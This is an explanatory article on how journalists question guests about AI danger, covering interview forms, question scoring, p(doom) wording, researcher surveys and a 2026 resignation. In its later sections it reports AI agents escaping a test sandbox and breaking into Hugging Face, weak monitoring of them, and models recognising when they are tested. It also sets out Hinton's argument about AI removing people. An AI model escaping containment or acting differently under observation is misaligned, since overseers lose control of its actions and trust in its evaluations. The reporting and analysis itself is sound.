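# How Journalists Interview People About AI Dangers, and Why Audiences Doubt the Coverage

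## What kinds of interview bring AI danger to a general audience?

AI-harms journalism is reporting and interviewing about damage that artificial intelligence does or might do. That damage varies widely in scale. Everyday harm is damage AI already does to particular people. In early 2024, a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used AI to impersonate his colleagues. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, which she holds responsible.

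Catastrophic harm is damage on the scale of a society or the whole human species. A small group might design a plague with an AI model's help and release it. Or AI systems that run much of an economy or an army might pursue aims nobody chose, and people might permanently lose the ability to correct them or switch them off. Neither has happened, so reporters have no victims to interview and no site to film. Coverage therefore relies on people describing what they expect, and much depends on who interviews them and how.

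### Talk for listeners who cannot ask

In a news interview, the interviewer and the guest both talk for the benefit of the public, which the sociologist Steven Clayman (2007) describes in *Questions in Broadcast Journalism* as an "overhearing" audience. One sign of this is that broadcast interviewers hardly ever say "uh huh" or "oh, really," as a listener in ordinary conversation does to show that she has taken in the news. They stay silent during the answer and then ask the next question, which makes the viewer at home the person the guest is telling.

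Viewers cannot ask questions themselves, so the interviewer has to ask for them. Sometimes interviewers do this openly, as when the host of the American programme *Nightline* asked an economist in 1985 why corporate mergers should matter to the millions of people who would never control a billion-dollar company. An interviewer who asks an AI researcher to explain "misaligned", a word for a system whose aims differ from what its makers intended, may already know the answer but ask because many viewers don't.

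Interviewers also speak for the public to challenge a guest while appearing neutral. In 1988 the CBS anchor Dan Rather pressed Vice President George Bush about the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over arms sales to Iran. When Bush protested that he had come to discuss education and the deficit, Rather cited a poll in which a third of Republicans believed Bush was hiding something. Clayman explains such moves by a conflict between two professional norms, that journalists should stay neutral and that they should hold the powerful to account. Interviewers often handle this conflict by attributing the hostile view to someone else. For example, an interviewer can challenge the head of a company without stating her own opinion by telling him that "critics call your warnings marketing."

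### Four kinds of broadcast interview

Most research on news interviews concerns politicians under pressure. Martin Montgomery, in *The discourse of the broadcast news interview*, thinks it is a mistake to treat these interviews as the standard kind, even though broadcasters regard them as the cornerstone of their public service. His typology has four kinds, which Rybak and Angus (2021), in *Tracking conflict and emotions with a computational qualitative discourse analytic support approach*, sort by who is interviewed: a public figure, an ordinary person caught up in the news, an expert, or a correspondent.

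In an accountability interview, a journalist asks someone with power to justify what they did or said. The obvious AI example is a company chief who has to explain why the firm released a model over the objections of its own safety staff. Montgomery (2024) points out in *From adversarialism to antagonism* that the guest answers for the institution as well as for himself. Montgomery also finds the form under strain in British broadcasts, mostly from 2022 and 2023, where questions give way to assertions and then to plain argument, and some guests reject the terms of the interview altogether. An AI executive can more easily decline to appear, since no law requires him to give an interview.

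The experiential interview is about what happened to someone and how it felt. A bereaved parent such as Garcia might describe how her son changed over his last months. Interviewers treat such a guest as a member of the public and seldom challenge her, which is decent and usually right. But this leaves her claim that the chatbot led to the death untested, unless a reporter checks it separately against the chat logs and the company's reply.

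A scientist who explains how a model could deceive its testers is giving an expert interview. These interviews are gentle too. Krause and Gilles (2026) note in *Expertise as contingency-reduction* that interviewers do not challenge experts as they challenge politicians. They studied experts on two German television news programmes during the first 13 months of Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine, and looked closely at 37 longer interviews with academics. The questions were mostly about the present and the future, and about what events meant for "us" in Germany. One presenter asked a military historian for his gut feeling on whether war was coming. The academics rarely cited research. They ruled out some outcomes, sketched scenarios and spoke of likelihoods.

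News interviews with AI scientists often follow the same pattern as the war coverage. The equivalent of the gut-feeling question is a request to estimate the chance of catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". An expert who answers with a number is giving a personal judgement, and if the interviewer does little to challenge it, the audience may never hear what it is based on.

Montgomery's remaining kind of interview is with a broadcaster's own correspondent, which journalists call a "two-way". *Types of interviews and when to use them*, Media Helping Media's guide for reporters, describes it as an anchor's interview with a reporter from the same news organisation. A technology reporter might tell the evening anchor why a resignation at an AI laboratory matters. The reporter can explain in two minutes what would take a scientist ten. But because the two are colleagues, the anchor has little reason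 to ask how the reporter knows.

Guests who talk about AI danger often belong to more than one of these kinds. A scientist at an AI company is an expert on the technology but also has a stake in what the public thinks of it. Media Helping Media advises journalists to ask whether an expert has a financial or political interest in the position before booking them. Someone who has just resigned is even harder to classify. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, could speak as a witness to life inside the company, as an expert, or as someone accountable for his part in its work. The role the interviewer chooses largely determines which questions will sound natural or rude.

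### Open questions, adversarial questions and how to score them

An open question, such as "What worries you?", lets the guest choose the content of the answer. It usually begins with a word like "what", "why" or "how". Montgomery contrasts open questions with closed ones, which call for a yes or a no. An adversarial question challenges the guest's claim, record or motive, or assumes something the guest would rather not accept. A question can be both open and adversarial. For example, "Why did you ignore your own safety team?" accuses the guest but leaves the wording of the answer to them.

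An interviewer can make an accusation through a presupposition, something a question takes for granted and the guest accepts by answering. In 1979 a BBC interviewer asked the British miners' leader Arthur Scargill about the difference between "your marxism" and a colleague's communism. Explaining the difference would have meant accepting the label, so Scargill had to stop and say that he had never called himself a Marxist.

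Clayman and his colleague John Heritage worked out a way to measure all this. They built it in 2002 to compare the press conferences of Presidents Eisenhower and Reagan, drawing on earlier studies of news interviews. Clayman, Elliott and colleagues (2006), in *Historical Trends in Questioning Presidents, 1953-2000*, then revised it and scored 4,608 questions from 164 presidential news conferences. The system has four main measures:

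- Initiative is how much the journalist does beyond asking one plain question. Coders look for a statement before the question, several questions in one turn, and a follow-up. Any two of these earn the point.
- Directness is bluntness. Coders look for polite frames such as "Would you care to tell us" or "May I ask", and a question without them scores highest.
- Assertiveness is how hard the wording pushes towards one answer. It applies to yes/no questions only. The push can come from a slanted lead-in or from a negative form such as "Isn't it time...?", which strongly favours a yes.
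- Hostility, which the 2006 version renames adversarialness, is opposition to the guest. A critical lead-in scores low if the journalist then invites the guest to respond to it, and higher if the question treats the criticism as settled fact. Coders also judge whether the question is critical as a whole.

An interviewer could ask the head of an AI company, "You promised to hold back any model that failed your safety tests. This one failed, and you released it anyway. Isn't that putting sales ahead of safety? And how could you sign it off?" The table gives the scores for this invented question and the share of presidential questions that reached the same level.

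| Measure | What earns the score | Score | Presidential questions at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Opening statements, then two questions in one turn | 1 out of 1 | 26% |
| Directness | No polite frame | 3 out of 3 | 76% |
| Assertiveness | The lead-in favours a damaging yes, and so does "Isn't that" | 2 out of 2 | 2% of yes/no questions |
| Hostility | The broken promise counts as fact, and the whole turn is critical | 4 out of 4 | 2% |

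The system also scores demands for an explanation separately. "Why did you" scores 1, and "How could you" scores 2 because it implies that no good explanation exists. "Would you care to comment on the release?" concerns the same event but scores zero on every measure.

Questions to presidents grew more aggressive over the half-century, with a dip from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, but most were mild. Even in the four-year term with the highest figure, Clayman and colleagues found an adversarial element in only 18% of questions. Their coders agreed most on features that are easy to identify. Agreement on negative wording reached 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It fell to 0.66 for the overall judgement of whether a question was hostile, so small differences on that measure deserve some caution.

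The scores need careful interpretation when applied to AI interviews. Initiative means less in a studio interview, where the interviewer can follow up as often as she likes, than at a press conference, where reporters often get a single turn and pack several questions into it. The system also scores a question's wording, not its truth, so the invented question above would earn full marks even if the company had never made the promise. Nor do the scores measure whether viewers learn more from high-scoring questions than from low-scoring ones, which researchers have to test by experiment.

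The terms "framing" and "false balance" apply to whole stories as well as to questions. Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of a matter so that the audience more easily adopts one view of it. For example, a reporter can present the same resignation as a warning to humanity or as a quarrel between rival firms. False balance means giving two views equal standing when the evidence or expert opinion is unequal. Giving each side equal time in a debate on whether chatbots ever state falsehoods would be a clear case. Experts do disagree about the chance of human extinction, so it is much harder to say how to divide the time fairly on that question.

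### From Hinton's departure to autumn 2026

Many of the guests journalists interview about catastrophic harm from AI are industry insiders who have warned about it. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), the business editor of *Fortune*, compared several of these warnings in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, and most of the dates and figures below come from his account.

- **May 2023.** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and later a Nobel laureate, leaves Google so that he can speak freely about the risks. He tells *The New York Times* that he used to think general AI was decades away and has shortened his estimate.
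- **30 May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signs it, as do the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- **May 2024.** Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleague Jan Leike resign. Leike's post, which says that safety has taken second place to "shiny products", draws 6.1 million views.
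- **October 2024.** Garcia files her lawsuit against Character.AI.
- **February 2026.** Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic's safeguards team and warns that "the world is in peril". His post reaches about 1 million views in 48 hours.
- **July 2026.** Two OpenAI models reportedly escape a closed test environment. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then sign a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing development.
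- **September 2026.** Coxon resigns and accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post passes 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backs him in public and puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Senator Ted Cruz calls the risk "scary as hell".

The view counts are only roughly comparable because they cover different lengths of time, but the jump is far too big for that to explain. Coxon's argument was not obviously new. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026 and a warning about the industry now reached people who were already angry with it. He also cites the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a belief seems more plausible as people keep hearing it. A cascade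 can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his being right.

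## How do interviewers word questions about AI danger, and what does each wording do?

Seven wordings recur in interviews about AI danger. The grammar of each favours some answers over others, and each rests on an assumption. The sample questions in this table are invented.

| Wording | Form | What it presupposes | Answer it makes easy | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability: "What's your p(doom)?" | Looks open, but calls for a single number | The guest has an estimate, and "doom" has one meaning | A round percentage | Reasons, time span, which outcome |
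| Scenario: "How would it kill us?" | "How" with "would", or a yes/no version with "could" | In the "how" version, that it could | A story | How likely the story is |
| Emotion: "How scared should we be?" | A question of degree | Some fear is called for | "Very", or "not yet" | Which danger, and what to do about it |
| Science fiction: "Is this Skynet?" | Yes/no, with a comparison | The film is a fair model of the danger | A laugh, or "closer than you think" | Dangers without robots or malice |
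| Motive: "Isn't this just marketing?" | Yes/no, often in the negative | The speaker gains from the warning | A denial | Whether the warning is true |
| Evidence: "What have systems actually done?" | "What", about the past | Past behaviour is a guide to the future | An incident | Dangers that nobody has seen yet |
| Remedy: "What should be done?" | "What" with "should" | Something can be done | A list of policies | Who would act, and whether it would be enough |

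These are tendencies, and a practised guest can get round any of them, as Scargill did with "your marxism".

### The probability question

The "p" in "P(doom)" is mathematical notation for "probability", as Kaste (2025) told American public-radio listeners in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

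*Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, August 2026) quotes Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, as saying about the odds, "It's not zero," and that anything beyond that would be guessing. Her answer is candid, but it could mean one in ten or one in a billion, so readers learn little about how worried she is. Other guests are bolder, and Axios lists estimates as high as 99.99%, from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist.

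Even a precise probability means little without a time span. Suppose a guest puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% over the next ten years. If the yearly risk *r* is constant, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for all ten years is (1 − *r*)^10 = 0.9, so *r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives almost the same result, but division is inaccurate for large risks. A 90% chance over ten years is about 21% a year, while division gives 9%.

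| Time span | Yearly risk if the total is 10% | Total risk if the yearly risk is 1.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.05% | 10% |
| 30 years | 0.35% | 27% |
| 100 years | 0.11% | 65% |

This conversion changes how two well-known estimates compare. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, which is more than 1.05% a year. Royle reports that Hinton put it at 10% to 20% within three decades, or between 0.35% and 0.74% a year. Hinton's range implies a lower yearly risk, although it sounds more alarming.

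Assuming a constant risk simplifies the calculation, but it probably doesn't match what these guests believe. Many of them expect the danger to arrive when someone builds a system much more capable than people. On that view, the risk is close to zero before then and high just after. If humanity came through safely, the risk might fall again, and the 65% in the table would be far too high.

The outcome a question names matters as much as the time span. In Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former forecaster at OpenAI, answered the title question by putting the chance of AI killing everyone at about 20% and the chance of some sort of catastrophe at about 70%. A reporter could have quoted either figure accurately and written a very different headline. Reporters also place numbers that measure different things side by side. Axios' *AI's extinction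 debate breaks containment* (2026) sets Hinton's estimate for extinction beside the 25% chance that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave for things going "really, really badly".

Some guests clarify the question before answering. When the podcaster Liron Shapira asked the American streamer Destiny for his p(doom), Destiny first asked which outcome Shapira meant and over what period. He then gave less than 1% over the next hundred years for an outcome with no humans left, whether from AI or another cause.

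A listener also needs to know whether the guest assumes that people will act on the danger. Suppose a guest puts the risk at 30% if nobody acts and 5% if governments act, and thinks there is an 80% chance they will act. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If she gives only the 10%, the audience won't learn that she thinks government action would cut the risk from 30% to 5%, which is the information a voter could use.

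Experts give different answers depending on whether a question assumes countermeasures will be taken. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in repeated rounds, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. With practical countermeasures, that number fell to five. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, so these percentages aren't comparable to estimates of human extinction.

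Guests disagree about what such a number is for. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied in an interview with *The Guardian* that he was not predicting anything, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means "Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang". He said he wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

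Huang is right that nobody has measured this risk. Hinton largely agrees, and Axios reports that he told CNN that people who give such estimates are "really just making a wild guess". But the risk may still be large, and Huang has no measurement to support his view either. The car comparison may mislead an audience, because the odds of a car rolling over come from tests and crash records, and listeners may assume that Hinton's 10% has similar backing. According to Axios, people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would a safety warning about a plane.

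### What surveys of AI researchers show about wording

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts about the future, has tried several wordings of the extinction question on large groups. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. Each researcher received one of three versions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the time limit. A separate question asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, would one day exist, and then to say how likely various long-run outcomes were, including "extremely bad" ones.

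| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from human inability to control future AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The second row is odd because losing control is only one way AI advances could end in extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but groups chosen at random should give consistent answers. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians from much smaller groups. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small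 shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

The median was the same with or without the hundred-year limit. Perhaps most respondents think the danger will come within a century if it comes at all, or perhaps they paid little attention to the limit. A reporter could accurately quote 5%, 10%, 16% or 19% from this one survey.

Wording had a larger effect on questions about timing. Some respondents had to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely, while others had to say how likely it was by fixed dates. The first group's answers put the 50% date 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. An interviewer who asks "When will it arrive?" may therefore get a much earlier date than one who asks "How likely is it in the next twenty years?"

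The most extreme case is a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses. Karger's team showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than the percentages people had given. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies that to her knowledge researchers have seen this effect only once, and that nobody knows which format gives the better estimate. She also doubts that people who write 5% mean a tiny fraction of 1%, since they could have written 0% or 1%.

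Some researchers object to the whole survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American* for its article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" point of view, and that some required respondents to assume the existence of machines that not every researcher expects. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risks carefully, and he wanted funding for research that would do so. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, complaining that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

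Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the last row of the table. The three extinction questions don't tell anyone to assume that such machines will exist, and they drew higher averages than the question that does. Van Erven's complaint is fair, but the results give little reason to think that more detail would have calmed people, because the version that named a cause produced the highest numbers.

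Grace told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In the FAQ she adds that people used to claim nobody in the field was worried, and that even rough guesses are enough to refute this. Governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway. She answers the charge of bias by noting that the invitation never mentioned risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about the subject had the same 5% median as everyone else.

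She concedes that experts' predictions change with the wording, and that nobody can tell how many respondents had literal extinction in mind and how many were thinking of "disempowerment". The survey is therefore good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but it gives little support to the claim that the chance of extinction is 5%. Only 15% of those invited took part, so the results may still be somewhat biased, though her check on the less interested respondents makes a large bias unlikely.

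Newer surveys suggest that the choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey of people who had forecast AI progress in 2025. Three-quarters of them gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, while 38% of respondents in the AI Impacts survey put the chance at 10% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the first AI Impacts question for the audience of an event at Harvard, whose median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine that nobody would intervene. But the audience had also chosen to attend, so the effect of the added word can't be isolated.

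*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may raise people's concern, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to read them.

### How it would happen, and how scared to be

A scenario question can draw out the reasons missing from a bare percentage, provided the interviewer asks for a mechanism. In *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, Brumfiel (2026) put the questions in a sensible order for NPR: "could it happen? And if so, how?" Asking only "How would it kill us?" skips the question of whether it could happen.

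In November 2026, Kennedy asked Hinton the yes/no version for Britain's Channel 4 News. Was there really a chance that AI could "rise up somehow and exterminate mankind" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*)? "I think there is a significant chance of that," he said, adding that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were putting far too little effort into working out how. He was worried that a super-intelligent AI might see people as an obstacle to getting what it wanted, and said it would then have many ways to get rid of them. The yes/no question didn't require him to describe any of those ways, and he doesn't in the exchange as Kennedy reports it.

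Hinton has given a fuller account of why an AI system might come to see people that way. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his view that AI could be dangerous even without a human villain. An AI system works towards whatever goal people give it, and may adopt subgoals, or intermediate steps, to reach it. Some of those steps could involve getting rid of people. Unlike the phrase "a significant chance", this argument gives a viewer something to examine. She might ask why a system clever enough to make such a plan would misread what its owners wanted.

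An interviewer can get both parts by asking two questions. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking, began an interview with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by asking, "If we build superhuman AI, is it going to kill us all?" Soares said yes, if people build it with anything like today's methods and understanding. When Greenberg asked for the basic argument, Soares replied that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and have very little ability to make them care about good things. This second answer is a claim about how AI systems are made, which other experts can dispute. Soares's forecast depends on the condition in his first answer, which is easy to lose in a headline.

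A vivid scenario, such as a plague or a seized power grid, may persuade viewers more than it should unless the interviewer also asks how likely each step is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, although adding details can't make a story more likely. The doubled median for "inability to control" looks like a mild case of this among experts.

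With the emotion question, the interviewer asks the guest to tell the audience how to feel. In Washington Week with The Atlantic's *Will we be ready when AI goes rogue?* (4 September 2026), Jeffrey Goldberg asked Josh Tyrangiel "How much should we be worried" about AI going rogue, destroying jobs and human relationships, and perhaps deciding that people are superfluous. "We should be very worried," Tyrangiel replied, and he turned to a recent hacking incident. Because Goldberg had asked about several dangers at once, viewers could not tell which of them Tyrangiel thought they should be very worried about. Goldberg edits *The Atlantic* and Tyrangiel writes for it, so the interview was close to a "two-way".

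William Brangham had asked about feelings more carefully a few days earlier, in PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026). He described what the AI systems had done and asked the researcher Gary Marcus, "Is it alarming to someone like you what these agents could do?" Marcus said it was, and that the lack of oversight alarmed him most. Because Brangham had asked for Marcus's own reaction to a particular event, Marcus could say exactly what worried him.

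Adding "really" to a question also changes its effect. CBS News' *AI risks* (2026) asked in its title whether AI will "really kill us all", and the segment set Hinton and Kokotajlo beside Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI programme, on whether to take such threats seriously. "Really" expresses the sceptical viewer's doubt, but it also suggests that the claim is far-fetched before anyone has defended it.

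### Skynet, and the laughter of March 2023

Ross Douthat opened the May 2025 *New York Times* podcast episode *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) by asking when Skynet would be "fully operational". Skynet is the military computer network in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and attacks humanity. The question was part of Douthat's introduction of his guest, Kokotajlo, so listeners heard the comparison before Kokotajlo spoke. It gives them an immediate picture of the danger, but the picture is misleading in some respects, because Hinton's argument about subgoals doesn't require an AI to be conscious or to hate people.

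An interviewee can also adopt an interviewer's comparison without either of them checking it. When Tyrangiel described AI agents that coordinated and sacrificed themselves for one another, Goldberg said it was like a beehive. "It's a hive mind," Tyrangiel answered, using a stock idea from science fiction. He had some basis for this, since by his account the agents had called themselves a collective. But a program trained on human writing can produce the word "collective" without having anything like a shared mind, and Goldberg didn't ask about that. Marcus admitted to Brangham that everyday language has few words for such behaviour that don't make the software sound human.

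Guests also use science fiction for their own purposes. According to 凤凰网, Hinton told *The Guardian* that AI systems had now escaped control and learned to communicate with each other, which people had dismissed as fantasy only a few years before. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a danger because it sounds like a film, but it doesn't show that other dangers from films will happen too.

The best-known case of a question about extinction being ridiculed came on 30 March 2023, when the Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy raised the subject at a White House briefing. A day earlier, more than a thousand technology figures had called in a letter for a pause in AI development. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Doocy first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's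 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers safety, civil rights and civil liberties.

Doocy then cited an expert who thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Reporters and Jean-Pierre laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked, and she said that there was "a comprehensive process in place". When he asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she cited the process again. The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at Soares's institute. Doocy had left out one of Yudkowsky's conditions. The fuller statement, quoted in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, is that everyone dies if somebody builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions.

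His wording made it easy to laugh. "Would you agree that does not sound good?" is a yes/no question with only one possible answer, and it concerns how the claim sounds. The understatement is a joke, so the press secretary could respond with another joke. "But is it?" was a serious question, but it came after the laugh and concerned only whether the idea was crazy. Only the question about what the government would do on regulation drew a substantive answer.

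Wording was hardly the only cause. Few people in that room had heard the argument before, and Jean-Pierre had no policy on extinction to announce. By September 2026, Axios reports, Senator Bernie Sanders was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Two months later, Kennedy asked Hinton about extermination in words no less dramatic than Doocy's, and Hinton answered matter-of-factly.

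### Motive, evidence and remedy

Suspicion about motive grew in September 2026, when Hubinger backed Coxon's warning a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Axios reported that many people took his post for a blunder or "fear marketing". The direct question, "Isn't this marketing?", is adversarial and easy to deny. Interviewers can also raise motive when the people concerned are absent. Tyrangiel told Goldberg that only a few hundred people, all at the leading laboratories, understood the technology. Goldberg added that all of them had financial incentives to grow their companies as fast as possible, and Tyrangiel replied, "Correct." Because Goldberg had made a statement, Tyrangiel only had to agree, and nobody from a laboratory was there to respond.

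An incentive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. Incentives can also work in either direction, since a company might talk up the danger to make its product seem powerful or play it down to avoid regulation. Huang, who dismisses Hinton's figure, sells the chips the industry runs on. Axios also notes that influential people in AI had made similar estimates for years before the share sale, so those estimates are hard to explain as a pitch for the shares.

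Evidence questions bring the conversation back to things a reporter can check. The incident that Goldberg and Brangham both discussed began when OpenAI tested new models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no internet connection. Hundreds of AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Tyrangiel, OpenAI had told the models not to cheat, then asked them to find a file that didn't exist.

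Goldberg's short follow-ups were his best work here. He asked whether OpenAI had done that on purpose, to trick them, and Tyrangiel said it was an accident. Tyrangiel also said that the AI, not the company, had committed a felony. Goldberg objected that humans had done it, because they had created the system. Tyrangiel then named two human failures, faulty instructions and faulty supervision. Without that objection, viewers would have heard mainly about how cunning the machines were.

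The guests on the two programmes drew different lessons from the same event. Tyrangiel described the defences the agents got through as "very, very well-secured". Marcus told Brangham that OpenAI's monitoring was weak and below industry norms, and he read out a log in which a model's output described its action as "arguably unauthorized". A viewer of the first programme would worry mostly about what AI can do, while a viewer of the second would worry mostly about a careless company. Both accounts could be partly right, because a firm may guard its network well and still fail to monitor its own experiments. An interviewer who had heard both guests could have asked each about the other's version.

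No past incident can show how likely extinction is. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The escape makes it more believable that future systems could evade their overseers, but it doesn't show whether they would try to, or whether they could keep doing so while people worked to stop them.

Brangham ended by asking Marcus what measures he would like to see "to try to guarantee a baseline level of security". Marcus wanted industry standards that change as the technology does, as in finance, with requirements to monitor agents and use the best sandboxes available. He also wanted criminal liability for companies that ignored the standards and caused harm. His answer was unusually specific for a short television interview, and it followed from the failures he had just described.

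Brangham asked only about a baseline of security, so Marcus never had to say whether better sandboxes would contain a system more capable than the people guarding it, or who would write the standards. Goldberg came closer to the question of who would write them by asking who in Congress was demanding answers from the companies. Tyrangiel replied, "No one," then called for international talks that would include China.

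## How did different interviewers question the same AI researcher in September 2026?

Jacob Coxon spoke to at least eight news organisations between 8 and 17 September 2026. His message was much the same each time, so comparing the interviews shows what each interviewer contributed.

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X late on Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years training AI models, the last four months at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He also urged other researchers to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path*, an article on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website, reports that he thought many OpenAI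 employees had not grasped what they were building. He thought Anthropic did understand the danger but kept racing because its leaders didn't trust anyone else to get there safely.

Interviewers kept returning to a line that appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026): "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all." Coxon said this could happen by the end of the decade. Strictly, the line is a claim about what AI researchers believe, and colleagues confirmed it the same night. Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that today's public models pose little danger, but that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system aligned with human goals. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable systems, wrote that extinction or something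 similarly bad could come in the next few years. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Hubinger was talking about the decade to 2036, though, while Coxon was talking about the period to around 2030. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years means only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. This is a rough guide because Hubinger said "more than" 10%, but his figure doesn't directly support Coxon's date.

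Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman pointed out in *‘Gambling with our lives’* for CNN that such warnings were not new. Anthropic itself began when employees worried about safety left OpenAI. Coxon's post reached a larger audience than earlier warnings had, with more than 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September, less than two days after it appeared.

### What Coxon's interviewers drew out of him

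Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed Coxon on the day he resigned. Axios and CNN's Anderson Cooper followed on 9 September. By the end of the next day, Coxon had also spoken to WIRED, CBS News, Megyn Kelly and NPR's Scott Detrow. Geoff Bennett of PBS interviewed him on 17 September.

Axios concentrated on Coxon's money. Its *Scoop* gives his answers without the questions, and opens by reporting that he quit two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, or become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which might rise in value if his warning made the technology seem powerful but would probably fall if governments slowed the industry.

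The interview also gave viewers two answers about safety to weigh. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would end up cutting corners in its oversight. He also said that models now know when they are being tested, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If he is right, a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

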